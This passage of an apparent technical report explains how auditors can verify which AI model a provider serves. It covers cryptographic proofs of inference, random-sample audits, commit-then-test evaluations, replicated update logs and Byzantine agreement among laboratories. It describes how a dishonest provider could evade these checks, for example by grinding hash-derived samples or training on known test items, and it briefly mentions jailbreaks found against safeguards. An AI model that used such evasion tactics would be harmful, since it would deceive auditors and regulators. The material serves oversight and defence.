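His objection is especially strong for model verification, because the party under suspicion often owns the machines. Imamura recommends that a neutral company host the TEEs that run audits, and suggests cloud providers because their data centres are hard for outsiders to enter. The same reasoning applies to the machines that serve the public, although a cloud company with a stake in the developer would be less neutral. A developer that runs its own data centre could use enclosures that reveal tampering,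 but someone else would have to inspect them.

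## Can a proof tie an answer to a committed model?

Trusting an attestation means trusting the chip that signs it, but a cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model) doesn't depend on the chip. The provider proves mathematically that the model it has committed to gives a particular answer, and the customer can check the proof on any computer.

Proofs add far more computing overhead than attestation. *FlashProve-Next* cites measurements by Cai and colleagues in which confidential computing cut a GPU's throughput by 2.9% when it handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. The leading proof systems take roughly 40 to 95 times as long as running the model.

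A proof of inference involves four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment C to its weights W.
2. A customer sends a prompt x and, if the answer involves chance, a random seed r.
3. The provider returns an answer y and a proof that y = F(W, x, r), where W is the set of weights in C and F is the exact computation that the architecture specifies.
4. The customer runs a program that takes C, x, r, y and the proof, and accepts or rejects the claim.

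The protocol should be complete, meaning an honest provider can produce a proof that the verifier accepts, and sound, meaning nobody can feasibly get a false claim accepted. If it is also zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

As with attestation, an auditor who never sees the weights can use such proofs to link a test to a product. If the test answers and the answers a customer gets later all come with valid proofs against the same C, they are all consistent with the same weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes one such system, points out that anyone can check a proof at any later time, so a regulator could re-examine the auditor's evidence years afterwards.

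### How a short check covers a long computation

A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose a provider claims that M = AB, where all three are square matrices with n rows. Computing AB in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers v and test whether

A(Bv) = Mv

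which takes only 3n² multiplications. For n = 4,096, that is about 1,400 times less work. Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. If any entry of M is wrong, the two sides agree by chance with probability at most 1/p.

This check would require the verifier to have B, which may contain secret weights. The sumcheck protocol, which Sable uses, gets around that. The prover claims that a polynomial g in n variables gives the total S when we add up its values at all 2ⁿ combinations of 0 and 1. It first sends a polynomial g₁ in one variable, which should be the same sum with the first variable left open. The verifier checks that

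g₁(0) + g₁(1) = S

and picks a random number r₁. The prover must then show that the sum with the first variable fixed at r₁ equals g₁(r₁). Each round removes one variable, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

A prover that lied about S has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a random r₁ almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. After the last round, the only remaining claim is about the value of g at one random point. In a proof of inference, g combines the weights with the model's intermediate results, and the prover settles this claim by opening its commitments at that point.

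Other operations in a model, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as polynomials. The prover handles them with a fixed table of inputs and outputs, and shows that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

The verifier doesn't need to be online to pick the random numbers. The prover can compute each one by hashing everything it has sent so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The prover can't directly choose a convenient number, because changing its earlier messages would change the hash unpredictably.

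All of this requires F to have one exact result. Floating-point rounding varies with the batch and the hardware, so most of these systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Arithmetic modulo p treats 5 and p + 5 as equal, so a dishonest prover could swap one for the other and still satisfy every equation. Solberg's prime is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.1 billion, and a single sum in a language model can reach half of that. Sable therefore also enforces limits on the size of every quantity, so that an equation that holds modulo p also holds for ordinary whole numbers.

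### From small networks to 400 billion parameters

The first systems of this kind proved runs of only small networks. According to Solberg, zkCNN (2021) applied sumcheck to convolutional networks, which mostly process images. In 2024, ZKML took 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors to prove a run of an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2, according to *FlashProve-Next*. That year, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU for a model with 13 billion parameters. In 2025, zkGPT reduced the time for GPT-2 to about 22 seconds.

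FlashProve extended the method to a much larger model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced it on 2 November as joint work with researchers at EPFL, MIT and elsewhere. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The prover works on a whole-number version of the model, made from a 4-bit copy released by a third party. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, or 1,000 in nine seconds, though it reaches that speed by proving 24 requests together.

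According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. A customer downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once, then an 18.78 MB proof for each 1,024-token request. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, with no GPU. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software on eight H100s across all runs, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The baseline for these figures is processing a prompt. Generating a reply usually takes longer per token, so the overhead relative to a whole conversation may be lower.

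One commitment covers at most 688,127 batches, according to Solberg, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. The provider must then make a new one, which a service with a million requests a day would need to do about every two weeks. The provider could change the weights at each renewal, so customers would need evidence that the old and new commitments contain the same model.

Solberg published Sable in the same month with different priorities:

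| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | About 32 billion parameters |
| Longest context | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checks random word choice | No | Yes, from a fixed seed |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB |
| Time to check | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Proving time relative to running | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |

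The last row uses different baselines, since Solberg compares proving with Sable's own program for running the whole-number model.

Sable suits an auditor of open models, where anyone can recompute its commitment from the public files. Its proofs reveal some values from the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve's commitment is hiding, and its users must get it from someone they trust to say which model it contains. Ticong warns in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that a customer who accepts the commitment from the service under suspicion has no independent evidence of the model's identity.

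FlashProve doesn't hide everything about a model either. According to Infobae, the architecture stays public, and the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk the prototype doesn't address.

### Why ordinary replies don't match

The FlashProve researchers also compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number model's choices. Ticong reports that none of the replies matched the model's top choice at every position. The researchers scored these replies directly and didn't generate full proofs for them.

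A low rate of disagreement per token is enough to explain this. According to Solberg, FlashProve's whole-number model and the 16-bit model had different top choices at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. If each token of a 100-token reply had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, the whole reply would match with probability 0.932¹⁰⁰, or about 0.09%, so we would expect 0.17 complete matches among 192 replies. A provider therefore can't keep its present service and simply attach exact proofs to the replies, but the result isn't evidence that anyone swapped the model.

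The provider could serve the whole-number model instead. Evaluators would then have to test that model, because results for the floating-point original might not apply to it. Solberg's measurements suggest the loss of quality can be small. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a test of general knowledge and within 1.7 points on school mathematics. But the whole-number version of an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, chose the same top token as the original only 86.3% of the time. None of these figures measures how the conversion affects refusals.

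FlashProve also has a looser policy that accepts tokens other than the top choice, within limits the user sets. Ticong points out that acceptance under this policy doesn't establish how the text was generated. A smaller model could probably write some replies that are close enough to the large model's top choices to pass. Karvonen and colleagues found the same gap in checks based only on a model's internal values.

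Customers also need to know which tokens a proof covers. By default, FlashProve checks only the token that follows the window of text. It also reports no measurable loss of speed when checking every token of a reply, so customers have little reason to accept less. Even then, a provider could cut off the end of a reply, such as a safety warning that follows a set of instructions, and the rest would still verify. Sable prevents this by also proving the stopping rule.

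### What Lean has verified

A mistake in the protocol or the software could let false proofs through. The FlashProve researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. *FlashProve-Next* adds that the Lean proofs cover secrecy for a single request but not yet for batches, which the headline speed depends on.

A slow verifier written in Lean has been proved to accept only statements covered by the soundness theorem. Most users would run a faster verifier written in C++, which has no such guarantee. The two agreed on every test proof, but those tests could have missed a bug that appears only on unusual malicious input. A customer with a lot at stake could run the slow verifier too.

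The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified either. This matters less for catching false claims, since a sound verifier rejects them no matter how the prover works. But a faulty prover could still fail to produce proofs for honest answers, or leak the weights it is supposed to hide.

Lean can't check whether a theorem expresses what its users care about. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand. This check matters more because Claude helped to optimise the software, which is why Anthropic included statements that people can audit.

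### Proving a random sample

Few providers would use 72 times the usual GPU time on every answer. A provider can get much of the benefit by committing to every run and proving only some. It records the prompt, the answer and perhaps the model's intermediate results, and publishes a commitment to each record. After the records are fixed, someone draws a random sample, and the provider has to prove or open the records in it. The auditor must count a refusal as a failure, or the provider would refuse whenever the sample included a false record.

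The formula for rerunning a random sample of answers also applies here. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance that 300 random checks catch at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951

or about 95%. If only 0.1% are wrong, the same 300 checks catch one with a probability of 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. An auditor who checks 300 answers and finds nothing wrong can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are wrong.

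Proving only a small sample of answers keeps the added GPU time manageable. Proving one answer takes 72 times the GPU time of processing a prompt, so proving 300 answers out of a million adds about 2% to the total GPU time for processing prompts. Proving 1% of all answers would add 72%.

The auditor can reduce the proving work further by sampling within each answer. *FlashProve-Next* describes Lim and Yong's *Seal, then sample* as committing to the values that pass between a model's blocks and then proving only a few blocks. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the method proved 5 of 163 blocks in 1,259 seconds. Three of the five were chosen at random from the internal blocks, so auditing one answer would have only about a 2% chance of catching a provider that altered one internal block. If the provider altered that block in every answer, auditing 300 answers would catch it more than 99% of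 the time.

Another method needs even less computation because it avoids a full proof. The provider puts all the intermediate values of a run in a Merkle tree. The auditor requests a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input, and checks that each value follows from the ones before it. Generating the evidence can take milliseconds instead of minutes. But the method assumes that models which behave differently produce clearly different intermediate values, and each check may miss a false run. It suits audits that repeat the check many times and penalize providers caught submitting false runs.

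### Keeping the sample unpredictable

The sampling calculation holds only if the provider can't predict or influence which answers the auditor picks. A provider that knew the 300 picks in advance could run the committed model for those and a cheaper one for the rest.

Using the Fiat–Shamir transform to choose the sample is risky for this reason. The provider computes the hash itself, so it can change an irrelevant detail, such as a random number in the commitment, and try again until the sample misses the falsified parts. In Lim and Yong's system, each try takes 12.5 milliseconds. If a provider had falsified half of the internal blocks, three random picks would all land on genuine blocks about one time in eight, so the provider would need about eight tries on average, or a tenth of a second.

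There are two defences. One is to take so many samples that retrying is hopeless. *FlashProve-Next*, which despite its name is an independent researcher's project and not Anthropic's, assumes that a provider may make up to 2⁶⁴ tries. If at least half of the computation is bad, k random checks all miss it with probability at most 2^−k, so the chance that one of the tries succeeds is at most

2⁶⁴ × 2^−k

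The system aims to keep this below 2^−40 and uses 105 samples for each of three kinds of check, or 315 in total.

The other defence is to use a random number that an outside source publishes after the provider has committed, and that the provider cannot influence. The source could be the auditor or a public one the parties agree on, such as a lottery draw. *FlashProve-Next* then allows for only 2³⁰ tries and needs fewer samples (153), partly because it accepts a higher risk of 2^−20.

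At the default setting in *FlashProve-Next*, a provider can skip just under half of the computation in every answer, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and always pass. Tightening the limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving by a factor of 6.6. The default is meant to catch providers who try to save money by running a smaller or quantised model, since such changes affect most of the computation. It offers little protection against someone who runs the full computation and then changes a few important words.

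*FlashProve-Next* works with the floating-point model that the provider actually serves. It compares each sampled step with a reference calculation and allows for the rounding error of that one step, so errors don't build up across the model. In tests on five models, it raised no false alarms in about 1.85 million blocks of computation. On a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 kinds of attack, including quantised weights, skipped layers and a changed system prompt. Producing a proof took about 103 times as long as generating the reply, so the project relies on proving at most 1% of replies to keep the total proving time manageable. These are one researcher's results, and part of the argument that the newest version preserves secrecy is still missing.

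### What lies outside the proof

A proof covers only the computation in F. If F is the language model alone, the proof doesn't cover the classifiers in front of it or the rules that route requests. Claude Fable 5 answers some dangerous requests with an older model. A proof could show that the older model wrote a particular answer, but it wouldn't show that the router should have sent the request there. If a classifier blocks a request, the main model never runs, so the customer can't get a proof from it.

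System prompts are easier to include because they are part of the model's input. With FlashProve, the customer has to know the full input to check the proof, so the provider can't keep its system prompt secret from that customer. *FlashProve-Next* puts hidden prompts and the sampling rule into the commitment along with the weights, and proves, without revealing them, that the provider used them. Its first version leaves out separate classifiers and text from other models, though a provider could commit to each classifier or other model separately.

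Proofs also can't cover answers that the provider never submits for audit. A provider could record and commit to all the traffic on one service while running a second service with no records. Customers can make this harder by refusing answers that arrive without a commitment and checking that their commitments appear in the published list, so that an audit sampling from the list could select their answers. These checks wouldn't reveal unrecorded internal use by the developer, because there is no outside customer to complain.

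A valid proof may also establish less about the model than users assume. *FlashProve-Next* describes an attack by Gong, Liu and Li (2026) on systems that publish the architecture and hide the weights. A provider fills most of a nominally huge model with zeros or simple patterns, so that it takes little compute to run, and then commits to those weights. Every answer still comes with a valid proof, because it was computed from the committed weights. The customer learns that the same model produced each answer, but still needs tests to judge its quality.

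### Commit first, then draw the test

A developer can also prove a test score without revealing its weights. It commits to the weights, runs the model on a set of questions, and proves that the committed model got a certain share of them right, so the developer can't make up the result.

A model can pass a test with a valid proof and still fail on new data if its developer knew the test in advance. Suppose a developer has the 200 dangerous requests that an auditor will use. It trains the model to refuse those requests and close variations of them, then commits to the model. The model refuses all 200, but on 200 new requests of the same kind, it might refuse only 120. The proof is still valid, but the test no longer represents the requests that the public will send.

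The developer should therefore commit to the model before the auditor draws the test data. If the committed model then refuses 157 of 200 randomly drawn requests, its refusal rate on requests of that kind is 78.5%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That margin is meaningless if the developer could adjust the model after seeing the requests.

Drawing the questions after the developer commits to a model isn't enough if the developer can guess them. Drawing 200 at random from a public list of 1,000 gives little protection, because the developer can train on the whole list. The auditor needs a secret pool, newly written questions, or a source so large that memorising it wouldn't help. If the auditor uses a secret pool, it can commit to the pool before the developer commits to the model, then draw from it using outside randomness. This lets the developer check later that nobody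 picked the questions to make its model look bad.

The developer also has to say in advance which commitment will be tested. Otherwise it could commit to 50 slightly different models, have them all tested and announce only the best result. Once the developer has seen the questions, it could tune its next model to them, so an auditor who retests after an update should wait for the new commitment and then draw new questions.

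## How do several parties stay on the same version as it changes?

A digest or a commitment describes a system at one moment, and a joint evaluation can outlast the version it started with. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private organisations spent more than a month, from 3 June, looking for jailbreaks in the model's safeguards. OpenAI kept improving the safeguards in response, as intended, so a result from the first week and one from the fifth may describe different configurations. The difference can be large. One jailbreak that OpenAI found by automated search let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark at first, but 0% after further changes to the safeguards.

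Changes can also overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three that affected its programming tool in spring 2026. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which it fixed on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, which it reversed on 20 April. Someone who used Claude Opus 4.6 at the default settings throughout would have gone through at least five configurations. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, which was hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

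Software engineers have long had a method for keeping several copies of a changing system identical. We assume for now that the coordinator, the party that sends out the updates, is honest, and that the only problems are machines that stop and messages that arrive late or get lost.

### Same start, same updates, same order

The method is state machine replication. A state machine has a state and a set of commands that change it. Each command is deterministic, so its result depends only on the command and the current state. If sₙ is the state after n updates and uₙ is the n-th update, then

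sₙ = apply(sₙ₋₁, uₙ)

Two copies that start from the same s₀ and apply the same updates in the same order must reach the same sₙ, even if one takes much longer. Lamport's *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) showed that an agreed order of requests is enough to run any state machine on a network of computers. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) splits the requirement in two: every working copy must receive every request, and all of them must process the requests in the same relative order.

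In a joint evaluation, each laboratory holds a copy of the state, which consists of the digest of the weights and the manifest of the safety configuration. An update might be a new checkpoint, a changed prompt or a new classifier threshold.

The order of updates matters. Suppose laboratories A and B both run the classifier cyber-3 with a threshold of 0.5, and the developer sends them two updates. Update P sets the threshold to 0.7. Update Q installs cyber-4 with its default threshold of 0.5.

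| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | cyber-3, threshold 0.5 | cyber-3, threshold 0.5 |
| After one update | P: cyber-3, threshold 0.7 | Q: cyber-4, threshold 0.5 |
| After both updates | Q: cyber-4, threshold 0.5 | P: cyber-4, threshold 0.7 |

Both laboratories have installed both updates, so their checklists would match. But A now blocks a request that scores 0.6, and B lets it through to the model.

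Schneider points out that the order of two requests doesn't matter if they commute, meaning that both orders give the same outputs and final state. Changing the system prompt and changing a threshold would normally commute. However, someone would have to check this for every pair of updates, and numbering all the updates is easier.

Even when two updates give the same result in either order, the state between them may be unintended. For example, OpenAI trains the classifiers that monitor GPT-5.6's internal activity separately for each model, so a laboratory that installed a new checkpoint a day before the matching classifier would spend that day testing a combination the developer never meant to run. The developer can prevent this by sending both as a single update, which laboratories must apply completely or not at all.

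### A numbered log

The coordinator can fix the order by writing every update into a numbered log. Each entry contains its number n, the update uₙ, the digest dₙ of the state that the update should produce, and the digest of the entry before it. The digest of the whole entry is then

hₙ = H(n ‖ uₙ ‖ dₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Entries linked like this form a hash chain, which works like the extend-only register in some TEEs. If A and B have the same h₄₃, all 43 entries match. A laboratory that receives entry 43 before entry 42 will notice the gap, and it should ask for the missing entry before applying anything.

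Laboratories with identical logs can still end up in different states. A disk may damage a weight file, or an engineer may change a threshold by hand to investigate a problem and forget to change it back. Each laboratory should therefore regularly recompute the digest of the files and settings it has loaded, and compare the result with dₙ and with the other laboratories' results. Comparing with the others helps if the coordinator's copy is the damaged one. All the laboratories must compute the digest at the same point in the log, since digests taken after entries 42 and 43 will differ even if nothing is wrong. The coordinator can arrange this by adding the digest request to the log as an entry.

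A large update needs advance notice. Downloading an 800 GB checkpoint takes about 1.8 hours at one gigabit per second, and longer on slower connections. For a similar problem, changes in group membership, Schneider recommends scheduling each change far enough ahead that everyone learns of it before it takes effect. For a checkpoint, the files and their digests could be announced in entry 44, and the files could be put into use in entry 47, after the laboratories have confirmed their downloads.

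A laboratory that joins late needs a copy of the current state and any updates that arrive during the copying. In Schneider's procedure, an existing member forwards those updates until the newcomer is receiving all updates directly.

### Repairing a copy that has fallen behind

A laboratory that was offline over a weekend can usually catch up by applying the log entries it missed. If its files are damaged, replaying the log may not repair them, and the laboratory has to compare them with a good copy.

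All Things Distributed's *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007) describes how Amazon keeps copies of data consistent in Dynamo, the storage system behind its shopping carts. Dynamo stores each item on several machines, typically three, and accepts changes even when some of them are unreachable, so the copies can end up different. Each machine keeps a Merkle tree for every range of data it stores, and two machines with the same range compare their trees from the root down to find the items they need to repair.

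Dynamo's items are usually smaller than 1 MB, which is about the size of the pieces in the Merkle trees described earlier for model weights. The amount of downloading a laboratory avoids depends on how much of the model changed in the updates it missed. If an update retrained 2% of an 800 GB model and left the rest unchanged, the laboratory would need to fetch about 16 GB. If the developer trained the whole model further, the laboratory might as well download everything.

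A Merkle tree shows where two copies differ but not which of them is right. Dynamo attaches a version history to each item to help determine this. If neither version descends from the other, it gives both to the application, which might combine two versions of a shopping cart into one. Laboratories shouldn't combine safety configurations, because taking the prompt from one and the threshold from the other could produce a configuration that nobody had approved. They should use the log instead. The correct copy is the one that matches the expected digest in the latest entry.

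### Continuing when some members are unreachable

The coordinator can fail too. Suppose it sends entry 42 to one laboratory and then crashes. A replacement that did not receive the entry might issue a different entry 42. Requiring every member to confirm each entry would prevent this, but then a single broken connection could stop all updates.

The usual compromise is a majority quorum, in which an entry becomes final once more than half of the members have stored it. A group of five needs three members, so it can continue with two unreachable. Any two majorities share at least one member, because 3 + 3 is more than 5, so a replacement coordinator that consults any three members will hear from at least one that has the latest final entry. If the network splits the group in two, at most one side can have three members, so the two sides can't finalise different entries under the same number.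 Consensus protocols such as Paxos add rules for when two members both try to act as coordinator.

Schneider shows that a group needs fewer copies if the others can always detect that a failed machine has stopped. In that case t + 1 copies survive t failures, whereas a majority quorum needs 2t + 1. Laboratories that communicate over the internet probably can't rely on such detection, because a laboratory that doesn't reply may have shut down or may still be testing but have lost its connection.

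Dynamo uses a more general rule. Suppose N machines hold copies, W of them must confirm each change, and R of them must answer each query. If R + W > N, every query reaches at least one machine with the latest change. A group of five could set W = 5 and R = 1. Any one member could then state the current version, but every update would again depend on all five.

Dynamo also relaxes its own rule when one of the usual machines is down, letting another machine accept the change and pass it on later. Customers can then keep adding to their carts, but someone may read an old version. That would be a bad tradeoff for an evaluation, because waiting an hour for confirmation harms a laboratory less than testing an obsolete configuration for a day.

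### A classifier update halfway through a test

Suppose A and B each run the model on their own machines and divide 2,000 dangerous requests between them. Each sends 200 a day from Monday to Friday. The log starts the week at entry 41, with cyber-3 as the classifier.

At noon on Wednesday, after somebody publishes a jailbreak, the developer issues entry 42, which installs cyber-4. A stores and applies it at once. The developer and A are two of the group's three members, so the entry is final. B's connection is down, and B goes on testing with cyber-3 until Thursday morning. If the model gives harmful replies to 10% of requests with cyber-3 and 4% with cyber-4, we would expect these results:

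| | Entry 41 | Entry 42 | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 50 of 500 | 20 of 500 | 7.0% |
| Laboratory B | 60 of 600 | 16 of 400 | 7.6% |
| Both | 110 of 1,100 | 36 of 900 | 7.3% |

The combined rate of 7.3% doesn't describe either configuration. It depends on when the update happened to arrive and how long B was offline.

The laboratories could have agreed to freeze the version at entry 41 until Friday. All 2,000 results would then describe one configuration, with a harmful-reply rate of 10% and a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. This is the best choice if they want to compare their methods or two models. But by Friday the public would have been using cyber-4 for two days, so the report would describe a classifier the developer had already replaced.

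The laboratories can recover both rates, 10% from 1,100 requests and 4% from 900, if they label each result with its log number. Each estimate is less precise than one based on all 2,000. The label has to record the version that handled the request, not the official version that day, or B's results from Wednesday afternoon would be counted under the wrong version. The same applies to hosted services that introduce changes gradually, as Anthropic now plans to do with some changes to Claude Code. The laboratories also need to shuffle the requests beforehand. If A had sent its biology requests early in the week and its cyber requests later, nobody could tell whether the rate fell because of the new classifier or the change of subject.

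If the report has to describe the new configuration, the laboratories can rerun all 1,100 requests from entry 41, which takes nearly three more days. Rerunning only the 110 that produced harmful replies would bias the result downwards, because cyber-4 may let through some requests that cyber-3 blocked, and the laboratories would miss those.

They could also save time by rerunning only the tests the update could affect. The manifests for entries 41 and 42 show which components changed, but people can misjudge the effects of a change. Anthropic tested its new line in Claude Code's system prompt for several weeks and found no regressions. When it later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now intends to run a broad set for every change to that prompt. Laboratories that rerun only part of a test should at least add a random sample of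 the rest.

If the parties rerun every test after every update, they may never finish. Over several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. UK AISI found new universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones. It makes sense to label every result with the version tested, which takes little effort, and to save full reruns for versions that someone is about to release or certify.

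Labels would also help readers of later reports. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from the scores it first published. If each score had a log number beside it, readers could tell whether the model had changed between the two scores.

### When the running system differs from the record

Replication keeps the laboratories' records identical, but it can't show that a running service matches them. The Claude Code bug of 26 March, for example, came from a change that should have deleted old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. The bug repeated the deletion on every turn. If the log had described the intended change in words, every copy would have been identical and wrong. A digest of the code would have identified the faulty version without revealing the fault.

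Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. One ran only on internal systems, and the other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build. To confirm that a running service matches the log, the group needs the attestation, proofs or repeated tests described earlier.

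The method also fails if an update isn't deterministic. If an entry were an instruction to train the model for 1,000 more steps on a certain dataset, differences in hardware, rounding or the random order of the examples would probably give every laboratory different weights. An instruction such as "download today's list of blocked terms" causes the same problem, because the result depends on when a laboratory carries it out.

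Schneider describes an industrial control program that repeatedly reads a sensor and adjusts a machine. Two copies of the program could read the sensor at different moments and make different adjustments. Schneider's solution is to have a separate process read the sensor and send the value to every copy. For an AI model, the developer should likewise do the retraining once and distribute the finished files. The log entry is then an instruction to replace the weights with the files that have a given digest, and following it has the same result at every laboratory.

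Sending a full 800 GB checkpoint to five laboratories means transferring 4 TB. If the developer has trained only a small adapter, it can send just the adapter. It can also send instructions for a repeatable quantisation, which are much smaller than the finished file, and put the expected digest in the log entry.

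## What changes when the parties do not trust a common coordinator?

A numbered log keeps laboratories on the same version only if all of them receive the same log. Suppose a developer sends entry 43 with digest X to laboratories A and B, but entry 43 with digest Y to C and D, each with matching files. All four laboratories hash their files, compare the result with their entry, verify the developer's signature and find nothing wrong. The hash chain doesn't help, because the developer can keep two chains that share their first 42 entries and extend both indefinitely.

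In computer science, a party equivocates when it tells others different things and each of them believes that everyone heard the same. A developer might do this to give auditors a cautious model and hosting companies a cheaper one. Equivocation can also happen by accident, for instance if the developer replaces a release without changing its version number and a mirror server keeps distributing the old one.

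A and C can discover the difference by reading their digests to each other over the phone, and the signatures let them prove it. A has a statement signed by the developer that entry 43 has digest X, and C has one that it has digest Y. A regulator who has never dealt with either laboratory can check both statements with the developer's public key. Without signatures, the regulator couldn't tell whether the developer had sent two versions or one of the laboratories was lying.

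The signed statements must include the model's name and the entry number, or the developer can claim that they describe different releases. The laboratories must also have confirmed that they hold the same public key, since a developer that gave A one key and C another could disown either key. A developer might still claim that someone stole its signing key. The two statements can't disprove that, but if it's true, nobody should rely on the key anyway.

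### Detecting a difference and agreeing on a version

Laboratories can detect equivocation only if one that has digest X compares it with one that has digest Y. If A and B both have X, they can compare digests every day and find nothing. But if A compares with B, B with C, and C with D, at least one pair will find a mismatch whenever the four digests are not all the same.

Comparing digests works for any number of laboratories, provided that a chain of honest laboratories connects two that hold different copies. Suppose A, B, C and D form a chain in which each compares digests only with its neighbours, and A holds copy X while C and D hold copy Y. If B is working with the developer, it can tell A that it has X and tell C that it has Y, and nobody else will notice the difference. A direct call between A and D would bypass B and reveal it. It also helps if laboratories forward the developer's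 signed statements as well as their own digests, because B could then withhold a statement but not invent one.

Once the laboratories have found the difference, they know that two versions exist but not which one to test. They could stop, which may be the right response in a safety evaluation. Sometimes they need to continue, for example if entry 43 repairs a dangerous fault in a classifier. All the honest laboratories must then choose the same version, even if some others are lying to them.

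An ordinary vote can fail without a trusted coordinator. Suppose laboratories A and B hold X, C and D hold Y, and a fifth laboratory, E, is dishonest. E tells A and B that it has X, and tells C and D that it has Y. A and B count three votes to two for X, while C and D count three to two for Y. Each pair follows the majority it counted, so the two pairs end up on different versions.

### Why three parties are not enough

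Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out when agreement is possible if some parties lie. When one party sends a value to the others, all honest parties must settle on the same value, and it must be the one sent if the sender is honest. The paper assumes that messages arrive reliably and that recipients know who sent each one, but not that a recipient can prove to others what it received.

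Under these assumptions, a developer and two laboratories can't tolerate even one liar. Consider three situations:

| Who lies | What A hears | What B hears |
|---|---|---|
| B lies; the developer sent X to both | X from the developer, "I got Y" from B | (B is the liar) |
| A lies; the developer sent Y to both | (A is the liar) | Y from the developer, "I got X" from A |
| The developer lies; it sent X to A and Y to B | X from the developer, "I got Y" from B | Y from the developer, "I got X" from A |

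If B lies, the developer is honest, so A must choose X. If A lies, B must choose Y for the same reason. But if the developer lies, A hears exactly what it heard when B lied, so it chooses X again. B likewise chooses Y, and the two honest laboratories disagree.

More rounds of messages don't help, because the liar can keep its story consistent. Pease and colleagues proved that this is true even if the number of rounds is unlimited. They extended the proof to larger groups by dividing the members into three blocks, each small enough to consist entirely of liars. A group of n parties can tolerate f liars only if n is at least 3f + 1, so tolerating one liar requires four parties and tolerating two requires seven. The developer counts as one of the parties. According to a later note on the paper, engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

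With four parties, a simple procedure works. The developer sends a digest to A, B and C, and each laboratory tells the other two what it received. Each then has three reports and takes the majority:

- If the developer sends X to everyone and C lies about it, A and B each have two reports of X and one of Y, so they choose X.
- If the developer sends X to A and B but Y to C, all three laboratories have two reports of X and one of Y. They all choose X, and C has to replace its files.
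- If the developer sends three different digests, all three laboratories have the same three reports and no majority, so they all record that there is no valid value.

Tolerating f lying parties takes f + 1 rounds of messages. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease retold the problem as a story about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a battle plan. Computer scientists have since used "Byzantine" for faults in which a machine may do anything, including send false messages.

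### What signatures change

Signatures remove the ambiguity in the three-party example. If B tells A that it received Y, A can ask to see the developer's signature on Y, which B can't produce if it lied. If B does produce it, A knows that the developer signed two versions and can send B the signed copy of X as proof. Pease and colleagues showed that when liars can withhold messages but can't alter them, the honest parties can agree no matter how many liars there are.

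The early methods needed a number of messages that grew exponentially with the number of liars. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, reduced this to roughly the square of the number of parties. In their protocol, the developer signs a digest and sends it to everyone in round 1. A laboratory that receives a new digest adds its own signature and passes it on in the next round. A digest that arrives in round k counts only if it carries k different signatures. After f + 1 rounds, a laboratory that has seen exactly one valid digest adopts it, and a laboratory that has seen none or several concludes that the developer is faulty. No laboratory needs to pass on more than two digests, since two different digests signed by the developer are enough to prove it faulty.

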